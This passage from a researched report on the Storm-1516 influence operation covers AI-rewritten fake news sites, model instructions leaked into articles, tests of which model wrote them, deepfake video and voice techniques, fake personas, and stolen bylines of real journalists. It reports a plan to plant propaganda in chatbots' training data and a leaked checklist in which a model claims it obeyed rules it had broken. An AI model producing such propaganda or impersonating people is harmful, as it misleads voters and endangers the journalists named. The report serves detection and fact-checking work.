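| Other countries and Dougan's own projects | At least 12 |

By the end of 2024, NewsGuard had linked Dougan to 171 sites posing as local news outlets. NewsGuard and Recorded Future count differently, so their figures don't give an exact growth rate. Recorded Future also includes some sites that aren't fake newspapers, among them a supposed French royalist party, a parody of NewsGuard and login pages for Dougan's software projects.

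The French figure also includes mirrors, which are copies of a site at a second address that stay online if the first disappears. The operators created these from March 2025, and Recorded Future's published list of French addresses reaches about 140 entries only if its more than 30 mirrors are counted. The number of separate French sites was therefore probably closer to 100. The operators used at least 43 throwaway email addresses to register sites aimed at France.

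The network first published in Turkish, Ukrainian and Swahili through Truefact. With a language model, the operators can easily translate the same stolen articles without hiring anyone who speaks these languages, but finding readers is harder. The existence of a Swahili site called Habari Afrika shows that the operators were interested in a new audience, but not that anyone in East Africa read it.

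Recorded Future nevertheless concluded that the operators had made "only marginal improvements" to their methods. They still registered fictional local newspapers, filled them with rewritten news, planted false stories and relied on influencers to spread them. The changes it noted were the mirrors, the self-hosted models, more imitation of real media and videos with the fake sites' branding. This assessment seems fair for the articles, since three hundred sites with the same template and the same unedited leftovers are mostly a larger version of what Dougan had in 2023.

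The repetition also helps researchers recognise Dougan's sites. A press report in the AI Incident Database lists the signs they use, including registration records, internet addresses, similar header images and layouts, and prompts or error messages left in articles. Some of the sites lasted only a few weeks, but the operators could easily replace them. After the BBC exposed DC Weekly, several close imitations appeared within months.

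Recorded Future thinks Dougan very likely ran the new sites with support from the CGE and the GRU, while gnidaproject is less sure he was still in charge.

### The PROPAGIA study

*Propaganda Forensics* (Icard, Vuichard and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of the articles themselves and covers the French part of the network. Its dataset, PROPAGIA, contains 2,646 articles published between December 2024 and December 2025 on 84 of the sites that VIGINUM and Recorded Future had exposed. The study compares them with 2,385 articles on similar topics from the same year, written by journalists at 12 publications of SIPA Ouest-France, a regional newspaper group. The operators had impersonated the group's main newspaper, *Ouest-France*, which gave it a reason to take part.

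PROPAGIA contains a median of 25 articles per site, but this is a poor measure of how much the sites published, because they were going offline during the research and only the remaining articles could be collected. All the sites have now shut down.

#### Leaked instructions

The researchers used a language model to search every article for traces of AI generation, and it found at least one on 50 of the 84 sites. It assigned each affected article to one category:

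- 115 articles contained comments by the model on its task, such as a note that the original article did not mention Macron.
- 81 contained an assumed identity, usually a claim to be an expert with more than 30 years of experience. Most of these came from a single site.
- 42 contained stray English, from whole summaries to garbled phrases that were half English and half French.

Together these make up 9 percent of the collection. The figure is approximate because the researchers did not check the model's results against a human-labelled sample. The stray English is weaker evidence than the comments because one example, an invitation to subscribe and get the latest posts by email, could easily have come from the website software.

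The most informative leak is a checklist at the top of an article about Ghislaine Maxwell, the associate of the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. In it, the model went through ten instructions and noted how it had followed each. Four concern the theft: to extract the main text, rewrite it in French, change the wording while keeping the substance and the people, and remove any mention of other media.

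The next five instructions set the political line. The model was to condemn Macron, condemn Zelensky, condemn Ukraine's military leadership, dwell on France's economic problems if the original mentioned them, and write positively about Vladimir Putin. The last instruction barred it from writing about anyone who did not appear in the original.

This last rule conflicts with the political ones whenever the original is about something else. In the Maxwell article, a text about Epstein, the author brings up Zelensky and notes "with perplexity" that his statements seem to contradict his promises. A little later, the article presents Putin as a clear-sighted observer of global excesses. The model nevertheless recorded that it had added nobody new.

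The checklist also recorded a direct condemnation of Macron, but the article doesn't mention him. The phrase cited as evidence, "we firmly oppose", introduces a sentence against conspiracy theories. The operators' instructions were more partisan than the article they received, and the operators evidently didn't notice, since they published the article with the checklist still attached.

The complete list comes from this one article. Other comments in the collection refer to similar instructions, so Icard and colleagues are probably right that the operators used a fixed specification widely. The operators could still have changed individual points between sites or over the year.

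#### Comparison with real newspapers

The researchers also compared the language of the two collections, using software that counts markers of vagueness, opinion and fact. The software measures objectivity by dividing factual markers, such as names, dates and amounts, by factual and subjective markers combined. The researchers measured quotation as the share of sentences that contained quoted words.

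| Measure | SIPA Ouest-France | PROPAGIA |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Subjectivity | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Objectivity | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Articles that share over half their sentences with another | 2.5% | Nearly 10% |

PROPAGIA's articles were less objective in 19 of the 20 largest topics, so the difference doesn't come from a few unusually political subjects. They were also more negative in tone and, by one measure, became more negative towards the end. The articles typically conclude by linking an ordinary event to a catastrophe and blaming the government for it. One accused Macron's government of worsening an already critical economic situation by ignoring thefts of expensive bicycles.

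The comparison does not show that AI writes more vaguely than people do. The two collections differ in purpose and publication quality as well as authorship, and the researchers acknowledge that the comparison cannot separate these influences. They argue that the leaked instructions help, because the instructions would produce several of the measured differences. This argument works well for the negative tone, which the operators had explicitly requested. It works less well for quotation, because an order not to mention other media would remove a reference to *Le Monde* but not a quotation from a minister.

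The repeated sentences are easier to interpret. The researchers had already removed exact duplicates, so the repetition they found was between articles that differed but still shared most of their text. Newsrooms also reuse background paragraphs, which may explain the 2.5 percent at the real newspapers. The much higher share in PROPAGIA suggests that the operators recycled the same material for several sites.

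### Testing which model wrote the articles

Icard and colleagues also tested Recorded Future's claim that the operators used Llama 3. They used RAIDAR, a method based on the observation that a language model makes fewer changes when rewriting AI-generated text than human text, because AI-generated text already resembles what the model would produce. If a Llama model wrote the French articles, Llama models should change them less than the newspaper articles.

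The researchers had seven models rewrite every article in both collections, using seven different prompts such as "Polish this text in French". They then calculated how similar each new version was to the original:

similarity = 1 − (number of single-character edits ÷ length of the longer text)

A score of 1 means the model changed nothing, and a score near 0 means it replaced almost everything. Three of the models were Llama 3.1 and the two uncensored versions that Recorded Future had named. The other four, Mistral, Zephyr, Gemma and Qwen, served as a comparison because nobody suspected the operators of using them.

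All three Llama models changed the PROPAGIA articles less than the newspaper articles, as Recorded Future's claim would predict. But Mistral, from the French company of the same name, showed the same pattern more strongly, and so did Zephyr, which is based on Mistral. Gemma showed the opposite pattern, and Qwen showed no significant difference.

The researchers conclude that the operators used Llama 3 models and potentially Mistral models. Mistral is plausible because its models are also free to download. However, Llama and Mistral may respond to AI-written French in a similar way, in which case the test could not tell them apart. The overall difference between the two collections was also small and explained only about 2 percent of the variation in the scores.

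RAIDAR can also only compare the models that researchers choose to run, and each of the seven needed an average of 95.5 hours on a specialised processor. None of them was a commercial model from OpenAI, for example, so the experiment cannot rule out that the network used one. The test adds only modest support to the case for Llama, which still rests mainly on Dougan's own remarks and the traces of his software.

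### Dougan's own program

A language model only produces text, so something else has to collect the original articles, pass them to the model with instructions and publish the results on hundreds of websites. Dougan wrote his own program for mass distribution, which is simulated in the hacked files. Bernhard calls this program the heart of the campaign.

The leaks on the websites indicate what such a program had to do. The scores on DC Weekly suggest that selection was partly automated. The requests for JSON suggest that a program processed the model's answer, and the unedited comments suggest that publication was automatic. These traces come from different sites and years, so they may belong to successive versions of it or to separate tools.

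In January 2025 one of Dougan's web addresses, darkpulsar.ai, briefly showed a login page with the slogan "Shining information to websites worldwide, like a pulsar beacon". The slogan would fit a program that sends articles to many sites at once. The script that French television filmed a few months later may have been part of the same system, but Recorded Future did not establish a connection.

*Dougan-Leak* (Wannenmacher, 2026) reports that the files also contain Dougan's plans to combine pro-Russian content with AI to get propaganda into chatbots' answers. Dougan had spoken publicly about influencing AI models this way in January 2025. The plan would give the filler a second purpose, since an article that no person reads could still be useful to him if an AI company's software collected it.

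## How are the deepfake videos and voices made?

Storm-1516's operators use AI to turn photographs of real people into talking videos and to generate voices that read out a script. Researchers know much less about the software used for these fakes than about that used for the articles. Some of the published articles still contained the operators' instructions to the language model, but a finished video rarely contains anything comparable, so investigators mostly have to infer the technique from faults they can see or hear.

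### Faces, lips and voices

To animate a face, the software needs at least one clear photograph and either a video of another person talking or a sound recording to guide the movement. The software was trained on many videos to model how faces change when people speak, blink and turn their heads. It applies those patterns to the photograph and generates the new video frame by frame. It has to fill in whatever the photograph does not show, such as the teeth or the side of the head, so several photographs from different angles usually give a better result.

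Many of the faults come from this guesswork. The lips may move out of sync with the sound, and the person may blink too rarely or at odd moments. Some programs animate little besides the head, so the shoulders and background stay almost still.

Face swapping is a related method that starts with footage of a real actor. Software replaces the actor's face with one it has learned from pictures of another person. The body moves naturally, but the new face may flicker around the edges, especially when the head turns or a hand passes in front of it. Because the method still requires an actor, it is much less useful to an operation that wants to save effort.

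Lip-syncing changes a smaller part of the picture. The software takes a genuine video of the person and redraws the mouth and lower face to fit a new soundtrack. The clothes, room and gestures are real, so the result can look convincing at first. Blurred teeth or a slight delay may reveal the edit, as may lips that stay open on "p", "b" or "m", sounds people normally make by closing their lips.

A synthetic voice can be ready-made or cloned. A ready-made voice needs only a script and is enough for the narrator of a fake news report. A cloned voice also needs recordings of the person being imitated. Some programs need less than a minute of speech, though longer and cleaner recordings capture more of how the person talks. The program converts the recordings into numbers that represent the voice, then uses them to generate new speech. The result may sound flat, stress the wrong words or lack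 audible breaths. Bad sound quality hides these faults, so they are harder to notice in a supposedly leaked phone call.

A fake witness who speaks to the camera needs both a face and a voice. A fake news report can be made without any animation, by having a synthetic narrator speak over photographs and old footage.

### The change in early 2024

VIGINUM reports that the operators were using synthetic voices and images by February 2024, which fits NewsGuard's account. Before then, the actors who played whistleblowers tended to hide their faces. VIGINUM argues that AI made these characters more credible because the operators could now show the witness's face.

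Viewers may recognise an actor who shows their face, but hiding it makes the accuser less convincing. Fact-checkers traced the supposed Cartier employee from September 2023 to a student who had apparently lived in St Petersburg. A synthetic face lets the operators avoid this problem. It also lets them impersonate a public figure, or an ordinary internet user with no connection to the story, though the real person can then come forward and deny everything.

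Synthetic voices probably helped too, because they can be given any accent. VIGINUM found texts and voices in French, English, Ukrainian, German, Spanish and Arabic in the operation's material. Using human performers means finding a suitable speaker for each language. The operators found an Arabic speaker for a story about Islamic State fighters and a Spanish speaker for one set in Argentina. But most of the performers, particularly in French and English, had a strong Eastern European accent, which could make a supposed American insider less believable.

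The operators also continued to use real people. VIGINUM estimates that they recruited someone to narrate, play a whistleblower or appear in a staged scene for more than half of the 77 operations it studied, which cover the period up to March 2025.

Others give deepfakes a larger role. *How Russia uses AI to meddle in midterm elections* (Gordon, 2026) quotes Yuliia Dukach, an analyst at the private intelligence company Molfar, who describes fake videos as the operation's main strength. However, the article uses clips of Julia Roberts and other celebrities as an example. Graphika, a company that tracks influence operations, covers what appear to be the same clips in *Russia-Aligned Influence Operation Targets US Midterm Candidates, German State Elections*, and attributes them to a separate operation called Overload and to the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The clips were also real footage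 with text added, so they are poor evidence of how heavily Storm-1516 relies on deepfakes.

It is unclear how the operators made their first deepfake videos and voices. VIGINUM understands from the *Post*'s reporting that Dougan's server produced deepfakes as well as text, but the server only started running in summer 2024. If that date is right and the first deepfakes were made earlier, they must have come from other tools, perhaps commercial ones.

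### The American fakes of 2024

VIGINUM counted at least 12 operations against the American presidential election between April and November 2024. The first was a video from April about a troll farm that the CIA had supposedly set up in Kyiv to help Biden beat Trump. In May, *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence agencies considered the voice in the video synthetic.

VIGINUM relays this judgement without the reasoning behind it. The agencies may have analysed the sound or had secret information about how the operators made the video. Their view deserves some weight because they had access to material that outsiders lack, but it concerns only the voice, not the pictures.

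On 1 August 2024, a CopyCop site called Deep State Leaks published three recordings of a supposedly leaked phone call between Barack Obama and his former adviser David Axelrod. They were meant to show that both men were involved in the 13 July attempt to assassinate Trump. VIGINUM analysed the recordings and concluded that they were probably AI-generated, and several news organisations and fact-checkers reached the same conclusion. The evidence of AI use is somewhat stronger here than for the CIA video, where the public has only a second-hand report of what the agencies believed.

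Both men have spoken in public for decades, so anyone cloning their voices would have had plenty of recordings. Even so, VIGINUM describes cloned voices of politicians as rare in the operation's output.

The operators have also faked a leaked call between Zelensky and his wife without any apparent use of AI. The speakers use Surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian, and VIGINUM thinks they were probably actors. The choice between AI and actors may depend on the audience, since many Americans would notice a poor impression of Obama, but few Western listeners know how Zelensky talks at home.

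In October 2024 the operators targeted Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president and a former teacher. In a video on X, a man calling himself Matthew Metro said that Walz had sexually assaulted him in 1997, when he was a student. Metro is a real person who attended the school where Walz taught. Several news organisations suggested that the operators had copied his features to generate the video, possibly from photographs on his social media accounts. VIGINUM calls the video a probable deepfake.

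Using a real former student's identity made the lie harder to dismiss quickly. A reporter who checked would have found that Matthew Metro had attended the school, and only Metro could say that he was not the man in the video.

The X account that posted the video was in Metro's name and was created in October 2023, a year before the accusation. The operators may have prepared it in advance, but it seems more likely that they acquired an old account and renamed it, because Walz did not become a candidate until August 2024.

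### Germany's 2025 election

It is harder to say which videos from the February 2025 German election were synthetic. CORRECTIV's *Influence operation exposed*, based on an investigation with NewsGuard and gnidaproject, reports that the operators used deepfake technology to spread false claims about German politicians, but it identifies only one video as a deepfake.

That video targeted Marcus Faber, a liberal politician who headed the German parliament's defence committee and strongly supported Ukraine. In it, a supposed former colleague accused him of being a Russian agent. A fake news site called Andere Meinung ("Different Opinion") then published an article about the video. The story came out the day before Germany's governing coalition collapsed in November 2024, which may be why it attracted little attention. Faber told CORRECTIV that he would have expected Russian propaganda to be more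 sophisticated.

CORRECTIV does not explain how its reporters established that the colleague was synthetic, and VIGINUM's discussion of the same story refers only to a video. CORRECTIV may well be right, because a whistleblower with a visible AI-generated face fits what the operators had been doing since early 2024, but an unknown actor would fit it too.

It is less clear how the operators made their video about Robert Habeck, the Green party's lead candidate. In the video and an article, they accused him of having abused a young woman years earlier. CORRECTIV writes that the operation's witnesses are either actors or deepfakes, but it does not say which appeared in the Habeck video.

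Some of the German stories hardly needed AI video, because someone could fake evidence for them with a printer and a phone camera. The operators cited an advertisement in a Nigerian newspaper to support a claim that the foreign minister, Annalena Baerbock, had met a gigolo on trips to Africa. Shortly before the vote, they spread stories that ballots omitted the far-right party Alternative for Germany and that votes for it were destroyed.

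### Three fakes before the 2026 midterms

The evidence is much better for the videos that appeared before the American midterms in November 2026. Fact-checkers examined them within days, and reporters spoke to some of the people whose identities the operators had used.

#### The supposed pupil in Texas

On 20 October, an X account in the name of Zyon Lewis posted two videos about James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas. A man in the videos said that Talarico had sexually assaulted him in 2012 at a middle school in San Antonio. Talarico did teach there from 2011 to 2013, and the real Lewis was one of his pupils. The operators had used almost the same story against Walz two years earlier.

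In Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026), Lewis says that he is not the man in the videos and that Talarico never abused him. He calls them "very bad AI" and suspects that someone took pictures and posts from his Facebook page. The fake X account's username is almost identical to the one on that page, which supports his suspicion.

Lead Stories, an American fact-checking organisation, ran both videos through a detection tool from the company Hive. The tool rated them 99.1 and 99.8 percent likely to be AI-generated and also identified the voice as synthetic. The fact-checkers noticed that the lips and face did not fully match the sound, the blinking looked artificial and the voice was monotonous. The man's body and the background were also unusually still, which suggests that the operators animated a photograph rather than swapping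 Lewis's face onto a filmed actor, who would probably have moved more.

Experts differed slightly in their confidence. Hany Farid, who studies deepfakes at Dartmouth College, considered the video likely to be AI-generated, according to MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), an Associated Press story. Jessica Brandt, a former American intelligence official, also used the word "likely" in Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Graphika called both videos very likely deepfakes, according to YAC News' *Russian operation's deepfake accused Talarico of assaulting a pupil* (2026).

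AI generation is a much better explanation for the video than an actor who looked like Lewis. An actor would not explain the frozen body, the artificial blinking or the detector's results, though Lewis's denial alone would not rule one out.

Graphika had high confidence that Storm-1516 made this video. Darren Linvill of Clemson University, who helped discover the operation, considered it the likely source of both this video and the next one. He found that accounts sharing the new material had also shared the operation's earlier stories.

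#### The dubbed newscast in Ohio

Six days after the Talarico videos, a one-minute clip appeared on X in the style of a report by Channel 19, a Cleveland television station. It contained invented accusations that Sherrod Brown, the Democratic Senate candidate in Ohio, had sexually assaulted former members of his staff.

Lead Stories' *FAKE Cleveland 19 Report* (2026) traced the fake video's opening to a genuine broadcast of 21 October. In both, the anchor announces breaking news and says the station is learning more about a story. She then discusses an attack ad in the race for governor in the genuine broadcast, while in the fake an AI-generated voice continues with the accusations against Brown. Both show the same time and temperature in the corner of the screen.

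The shared opening would have saved the operators work, because the anchor's lips already matched the first few words. The video could then cut to photographs of Brown's former staff while the voice kept talking, so it would have needed little or no lip-syncing. That may be why Farid called it a "fairly low-tech fake", even though he thought somebody had probably used AI to make or manipulate it.

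Hive's tool rated a nine-second excerpt from the beginning 88.4 percent likely to contain AI-generated speech. The Talarico videos scored higher, but those scores were for the picture, so the numbers are not directly comparable. The excerpt may also mix the anchor's real voice with a synthetic one.

The other evidence is stronger than the score. Lead Stories found the original broadcast, so it could compare the two versions, and found no matching story on the station's website. Haya Akbik, a former intern whose picture appears in the clip, told the Associated Press that the claims attributed to her were entirely made up.

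NewsGuard attributed the clip to Storm-1516 because of its format and the way it spread, which Lead Stories rightly describes as circumstantial evidence. The Baltic campaigns provide further support, because the X account ROYALMRBADNEWS shared the Brown clip, and DFRLab had already identified that account as an early source of false stories about the Baltic states that August. However, an account that X has since suspended posted the clip more than seven hours before ROYALMRBADNEWS did.

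#### The axe story in Maine

The third fake was about Troy Jackson, the Democratic Senate candidate in Maine. A clip in the style of the local station WABI claimed that he had threatened to cut his staff in half with an axe. The station's general manager said that WABI had not produced, aired or authorised the clip, according to Newsroom America's *Lead Stories Flags AI-Generated Fake TV News Clips and Fabricated Trump Post* (2026). Hive's tool rated the audio 99.1 percent likely to be AI-generated.

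YAC News describes the clip as another genuine local broadcast with a synthetic voice dubbed over it, and attributes it to Storm-1516. There is good evidence that the voice is fake, but the link to Storm-1516 is less well documented than in the other two cases, where several research groups published their own conclusions.

Other campaigns in 2026 relied much less on synthetic people. Between 30 July and 17 August, the operators spread four false stories about the Baltic states. According to DFRLab, that campaign typically used cloned websites and copied media logos.

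### Quality, cost and speed

The midterm videos don't fit well with Stephanie Baker's remark that the fakes had become much harder to spot. Lewis saw at once that the man was a bad imitation of him, and the Brown clip was made by simple dubbing.

Both observations could be right. In 2025, VIGINUM had already described the operation's videos as uneven in quality. Better software would not necessarily change that if nobody fixes the remaining faults. The operators may also have decided that a mediocre video is good enough, because many people will watch it once on a phone. Fact-checkers are more likely to catch clumsy fakes, so the published cases may make the operators look less skilled than they are.

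Nobody has published the cost of a single video. In 2025 VIGINUM thought the operators were putting considerable organisation and resources into their videos, including recruiting actors and using relatively advanced deepfake technology. Capital News Service's *experts warn of future campaigns made fake thanks to ai* (2026), a general article about election deepfakes, relays the view that they are easier to make than they were one or two years earlier.

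The dubbed newscasts must have been particularly cheap to make, because the television stations had already supplied the studio, the presenter and the graphics. The operators needed only a script, a synthetic voice and some editing. When they use an actor to play a witness, they have to film the performance again if the story changes. With a synthetic voice, they can change a name or an accusation by editing the script.

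The dates of some fakes put an upper limit on how long they took to make. The Brown clip appeared five days after the broadcast it was based on. The earliest known post of the version of Zelensky's April 2026 address with the stolen Cézanne also came five days after the genuine address. In 2024, the Obama recordings appeared 19 days after the assassination attempt they were supposed to explain.

These three cases are too few to show that production has become faster. The operators also choose when to publish, so the work may have taken only hours in each case. They released the Talarico videos the day after early voting began in Texas, but could have finished them weeks earlier.

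## Who are the fake journalists and whistleblowers?

The people who present Storm-1516's stories are hired performers, invented people who exist only as a name and a picture, or working reporters whose names the operators have stolen. They give an invented story a named source, an eyewitness or the appearance of an investigation. For example, the claim that Olena Zelenska spent $1.1 million at Cartier would be only a rumour without a persona, but other websites could report it as the account of a supposed dismissed employee who had a receipt.

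The technique is much older than AI. *Infektion's Evolution* (Linvill and Warren, 2023) compares it to a Soviet campaign that blamed the United States for AIDS. That campaign began in 1983 with a letter, supposedly from a respected American scientist, in an Indian newspaper that the KGB had created. Later Soviet propaganda could cite the letter. Storm-1516's operators use video instead. Linvill and Warren found 12 DC Weekly stories from the second half of 2023 that all started with a supposed witness speaking on a newly active social media account.

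### Hired actors

The Cartier video appeared on YouTube on 30 September 2023, as a screen recording of an Instagram clip. According to the fact-checking site Snopes, the woman in it said she had recently moved from Benin and had worked for a few weeks as a sales intern at Cartier's Fifth Avenue shop. She claimed that Zelenska had lost her temper with her and got her fired, and said she had taken a copy of the receipt on her way out. The receipt stayed on screen just long enough for viewers to take a screenshot.

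The operators had thought about the character. The woman's West African accent suited her story, which a French-language news site in Burkina Faso was the first to report. Linvill and Warren noticed that most of the performers in the 12 stories appeared to be of African or Arab descent. They argue that this made the videos more credible in those communities and the Russian origin less obvious. Making the woman an intern also made sense, because people wouldn't expect to find a public record of someone who worked in a shop for a few weeks.

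Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2023) pointed out that the woman in the video never gave her full name or explained how she got a customer's receipt. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russians spread fake about Zelenska buying US$1 worth of jewellery in US* (2023) noted that she called the first lady "Zelenskaya", the Russian form of the surname. A week after the video appeared, the Italian news site Open traced her to St Petersburg and found that she managed a salon as well as studying.

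VIGINUM found another performer, a French speaker, in three operations. The operators filmed him twice in Paris and once in Courchevel. In one video he interviewed passers-by to support a false story that Paris would rename a bridge in honour of the Red Army. In another he posed as a reporter for a fake outlet investigating Zelensky's property in France.

The Courchevel video, from late November 2024, shows why a performer on location is useful. DW's *Fact check* (2024) describes a man in a blue jacket who stands in the snow with his hood up, points at the Palace des Neiges hotel and says that somebody famous has bought it. A presenter in what looks like a television studio then names Zelensky as the buyer. The video probably showed the right building, so comparing it with photographs of the hotel would not have exposed the false claim about ownership. A Monaco company told DW that it had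 bought the hotel in October 2023 and was renovating it.

Reusing the same man helped researchers connect the stories. In its *Disinformation update* on the hotel, gnidaproject wrote that the correspondent sounded like the man in the bridge video. It was cautious because the earlier video did not fully show the man's face and its researchers had no expertise in comparing voices. VIGINUM said outright in May 2025 that he was the same person, but did not explain how it reached that conclusion. Neither has published his name.

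### Invented reporters

Mohammed al-Alawi, the source of the operation's first known story, also appeared on camera. The Irish Times' *Fake news with plot twists* (2024), a reprinted *New York Times* article, describes him as a young man in a poorly lit room, reading from a computer screen reflected in his thick glasses. He called himself an investigative journalist and showed photographs of a villa and a purchase contract. He seems to have been a real person playing a part, but nobody has established who he was.

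On 22 August 2023, two days after the video came out, the Nigerian newspaper *Punch* ran the claim as a paid article. Its author, Arthur Nkono, does not appear to have written anything else. He quoted a political scientist who seems to exist only in stories about Zelensky's supposed villa. Readers would have seen one reporter's claim repeated by a second and explained by an expert, but all three people were probably invented. Eight days after the video appeared, Russian state television was calling al-Alawi a renowned investigative journalist.

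Simple checks did not support his biography. ISD's *Fake investigative journalists, Kremlin's latest effort to discredit President Zelenskyy* (2024) notes that the YouTube account was new and had no followers. The New Arab's *Pro-Russia disinfo behind claim 'Ukraine killed Egyptian journalist'* (2024) reports that Egypt's journalists' syndicate spent three days looking for him and his work and found neither. A reporter in Hurghada, the nearest city to the villa, said the local press had never heard of him.

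The operators later faked al-Alawi's murder. On 21 December, a YouTube channel called "Egypt News", created the day before, posted two short videos. One showed a dark street corner where the murder had supposedly happened. In the other, a man posing as al-Alawi's brother covered his face with his hand and accused Ukraine, citing the police. He also said the villa had been his brother's first big assignment.

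The sequel addressed two weaknesses in the original story. It presented the villa as his first assignment, which would explain why nobody could find earlier articles by him, but this contradicted Russian television's description of him. It also said he was dead, which would explain why nobody could question him. Linvill told the *New York Times* that the operators had never brought back a character before.

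The Egyptian site El-Mostaqbal added to the story by reporting that al-Alawi had died of fractures, bruises and a severe brain injury, but later deleted the article, according to the American broadcaster VOA. The Swedish broadcaster SVT found in *How pro-Russian disinformation is laundered* that two of the three Egyptian newspapers that ran the murder story had carried earlier fakes from the same campaign.

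Both videos had the same garbled English description, "the materials for the article journalist". The interviewer, "Mohamad Fathi", looked to The New Arab like an AI-generated avatar, and his intonation and pronunciation closely resembled al-Alawi's. If the operators used the same performer for both, the man who played the supposedly murdered journalist also interviewed the journalist's brother. An AI-generated avatar would slightly predate February 2024, when VIGINUM says the use of synthetic images and voices began, but The New Arab judged it only by its appearance.

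The operators soon repeated the trick with "Shahzad Nasir", who claimed to work for Emirates 24/7, an English-language outlet in Dubai, but apparently had no articles there. In November 2023 he presented the story about Zelensky's two yachts. The BBC showed that the yachts were still for sale. In February 2024 Nasir returned and said the buyers had abandoned the purchase because he had exposed it. This new version incorporated the fact-check, so the story was harder to disprove by pointing to the unsold yachts.

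### Giving a persona a past

A new account with a single video looks suspicious, so the operators sometimes prepare a persona in advance. VIGINUM traced how they prepared "Jules Vincent", supposedly a French-speaking freelance environmental journalist. His X account, created in 2018, began posting about ecology on 15 November 2023, at times in shaky French. Twelve days later, a YouTube account in the same name published a video claiming that Zelensky and the billionaire philanthropist George Soros planned to bury toxic waste in Ukraine.

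The video linked to Vincent's X account, where his posts made him appear genuinely interested in the subject. The operators, posting as Vincent, then thanked a pro-Russian account for sharing his work. They continued to post about ecology until early December, then gradually abandoned the account.

One supposed journalist's account was five years old but had only two weeks of posts, so the operators had probably bought it. Three YouTube accounts that they used for different stories in September 2023 were all created on 30 September 2022, almost a year before the first known Storm-1516 operation. VIGINUM concludes that they probably came from one supplier. In several cases the operators deleted an account or made it private after the story had spread, which left less for researchers to examine later.

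A fake journalist can also build a publication record in real outlets. In a later *Disinformation update*, gnidaproject examined "Istvan Toth", who described himself as a Hungarian freelance journalist and political analyst. His articles attacking Ukraine and the EU appeared in *American Thinker*, a conservative American magazine, and on several other sites in early 2026, and his profile listed them as credentials. The researchers found nothing by him from before 2026 and consider him most likely fake. It is less certain that the Storm-1516 team created him. Accounts that distribute its stories promoted one of his articles, but gnidaproject notes that it did not look like the team's usual work.

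### A newsroom of borrowed faces

The fake newspaper DC Weekly listed 17 authors, some with thousands of articles to their names. Linvill and Warren concluded that none appeared to be genuine. The Cartier story carried the byline of Jessica Devlin, the site's senior political correspondent. Her biography described her as a "highly acclaimed journalist" who had joined in 2016, five years before the website started operating in that form. Her photograph showed the bestselling author Judy Batalion.

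Nobody seems to have checked the staff page carefully. The operators used Batalion's picture again for "Mandy Lewis", and a photograph of a German IT worker for "Tina Morris", a crime reporter. The name Devlin was another slip, because the first author on the website of a security firm linked to Dougan had the same name. Linvill and Warren thought AI had very likely written the site's "About Us" page. A language model could have produced the biographies just as easily, but Linvill and Warren did not test those.

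Two of the portraits showed real pro-Russian writers. "Nina Foster" had the face of Sonja van den Ende, a Dutch activist who had been the first to post the al-Alawi story on X, and the profile linked to van den Ende's email address. "Paul Martin" had the face of George Eliason, an American in eastern Ukraine, and the profile linked to Eliason's X account. Linvill and Warren suggest that both had appeared under their own names on an earlier version of the site and that the operators had not fully removed their details.

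### Stolen names

In 2025 the operators began publishing stories under the names of real journalists. The Insider's *Russian propaganda group Storm-1516 is using identities of real journalists* reported that gnidaproject had found at least four cases on fake websites, in stories about Moldova, Armenia, France and Germany.

Steven Morris, a reporter at *The Guardian*, was one of the victims. In January 2026, a fake news site published an article under his name to accompany a video about AstraZeneca, the British-Swedish drug company. The operators claimed that the Ukrainian politician Oleksiy Chernyshov had used international aid money to buy 1 percent of the company for Zelensky. Neither Morris nor *The Guardian* seems to have commented publicly.

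Stealing a real journalist's name avoids the problem that exposed al-Alawi, because anyone who searches for Steven Morris will find a real reporter and his articles. But a careful reader might wonder why a *Guardian* journalist had published such a big story somewhere else.

The operators have repeatedly made the mistake of using the names of journalists who work for other outlets. They put the name of Deirdre Durkan-Simonds, who edits American showbusiness news at the *Daily Mail*, on a fake *Daily Express* story about an aircraft accident involving the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz. A fake "Toronto Journal" listed four journalists who work for the *Toronto Star*. These choices suggest that the operators often use whatever name and photograph they can find.

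Some journalists appear to have been chosen more deliberately. Euronews' *False claims and stolen bylines* (2025) describes the case of Radu Dumitrescu, a Romanian journalist who covers election interference in Romania and Moldova. In May 2025 his name appeared on a story that accused Moldova's president, Maia Sandu, of embezzling $2.6 million in American aid. His usual subject made the byline plausible. A former Moscow correspondent of *Le Monde* who had written about Vladimir Putin's bunker found his name on a false story about a bunker for Macron.

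The operators also mix real and invented details. On a site called the "London Telegraph", they gave the headshot of Helen Brown, an arts journalist who writes for the real *Telegraph*, to an invented reporter called Charlotte Davies. A search for the invented name would not have led to Brown, and she found out only because a fact-checker at the news agency AFP noticed and contacted her.

### The effect on the real journalists

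Romain Fiaschetti, who writes about entertainment for the French magazine *Public*, learned that a fake news site was using his name when a gynaecologist asked him on Facebook whether he had written an article she had read there. It claimed that the French nuclear company Orano was bribing Armenian officials to take its waste. The site, CourrierFrance24, had five or six pages of articles under his name. When he tried to email the site, his message bounced.

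Azerbaijani journalists then congratulated Fiaschetti on an excellent investigation. He told Euronews that he was scared of threats from people the story had angered. He posted disclaimers and complained to the police about identity theft, but did not know whether the complaint had led to anything. *Public* discovered that the site had impersonated several of its journalists. The magazine's editor-in-chief said it had contacted its lawyer and would probably take legal action, according to The Record's *Russia-linked group spoofing European journalists to spread disinformation*.

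The Economist's *How France learned to fight Russian disinformation* (2026) reports that a fake news site used the name and photograph of Victor Cousin, a 26-year-old reporter at *Le Parisien*, for a story linking Macron to Jeffrey Epstein. Cousin found out when NewsGuard messaged him at 1.22am on 5 February 2026. He too went to the police. In an AFP report published by the South African broadcaster eNCA, he says the officer "stared at me with wide eyes, unable to comprehend what I was saying".

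The site went offline that same day. Reuters' *Pro-Russia disinformation falsely links Macron to Epstein, French government source says* (2026) reports that it had imitated *France-Soir*, a French online newspaper, which had complained. The accompanying video remained on X. A few weeks earlier, the real *France-Soir* had itself published a Storm-1516 story about a supposed leak of French military names.

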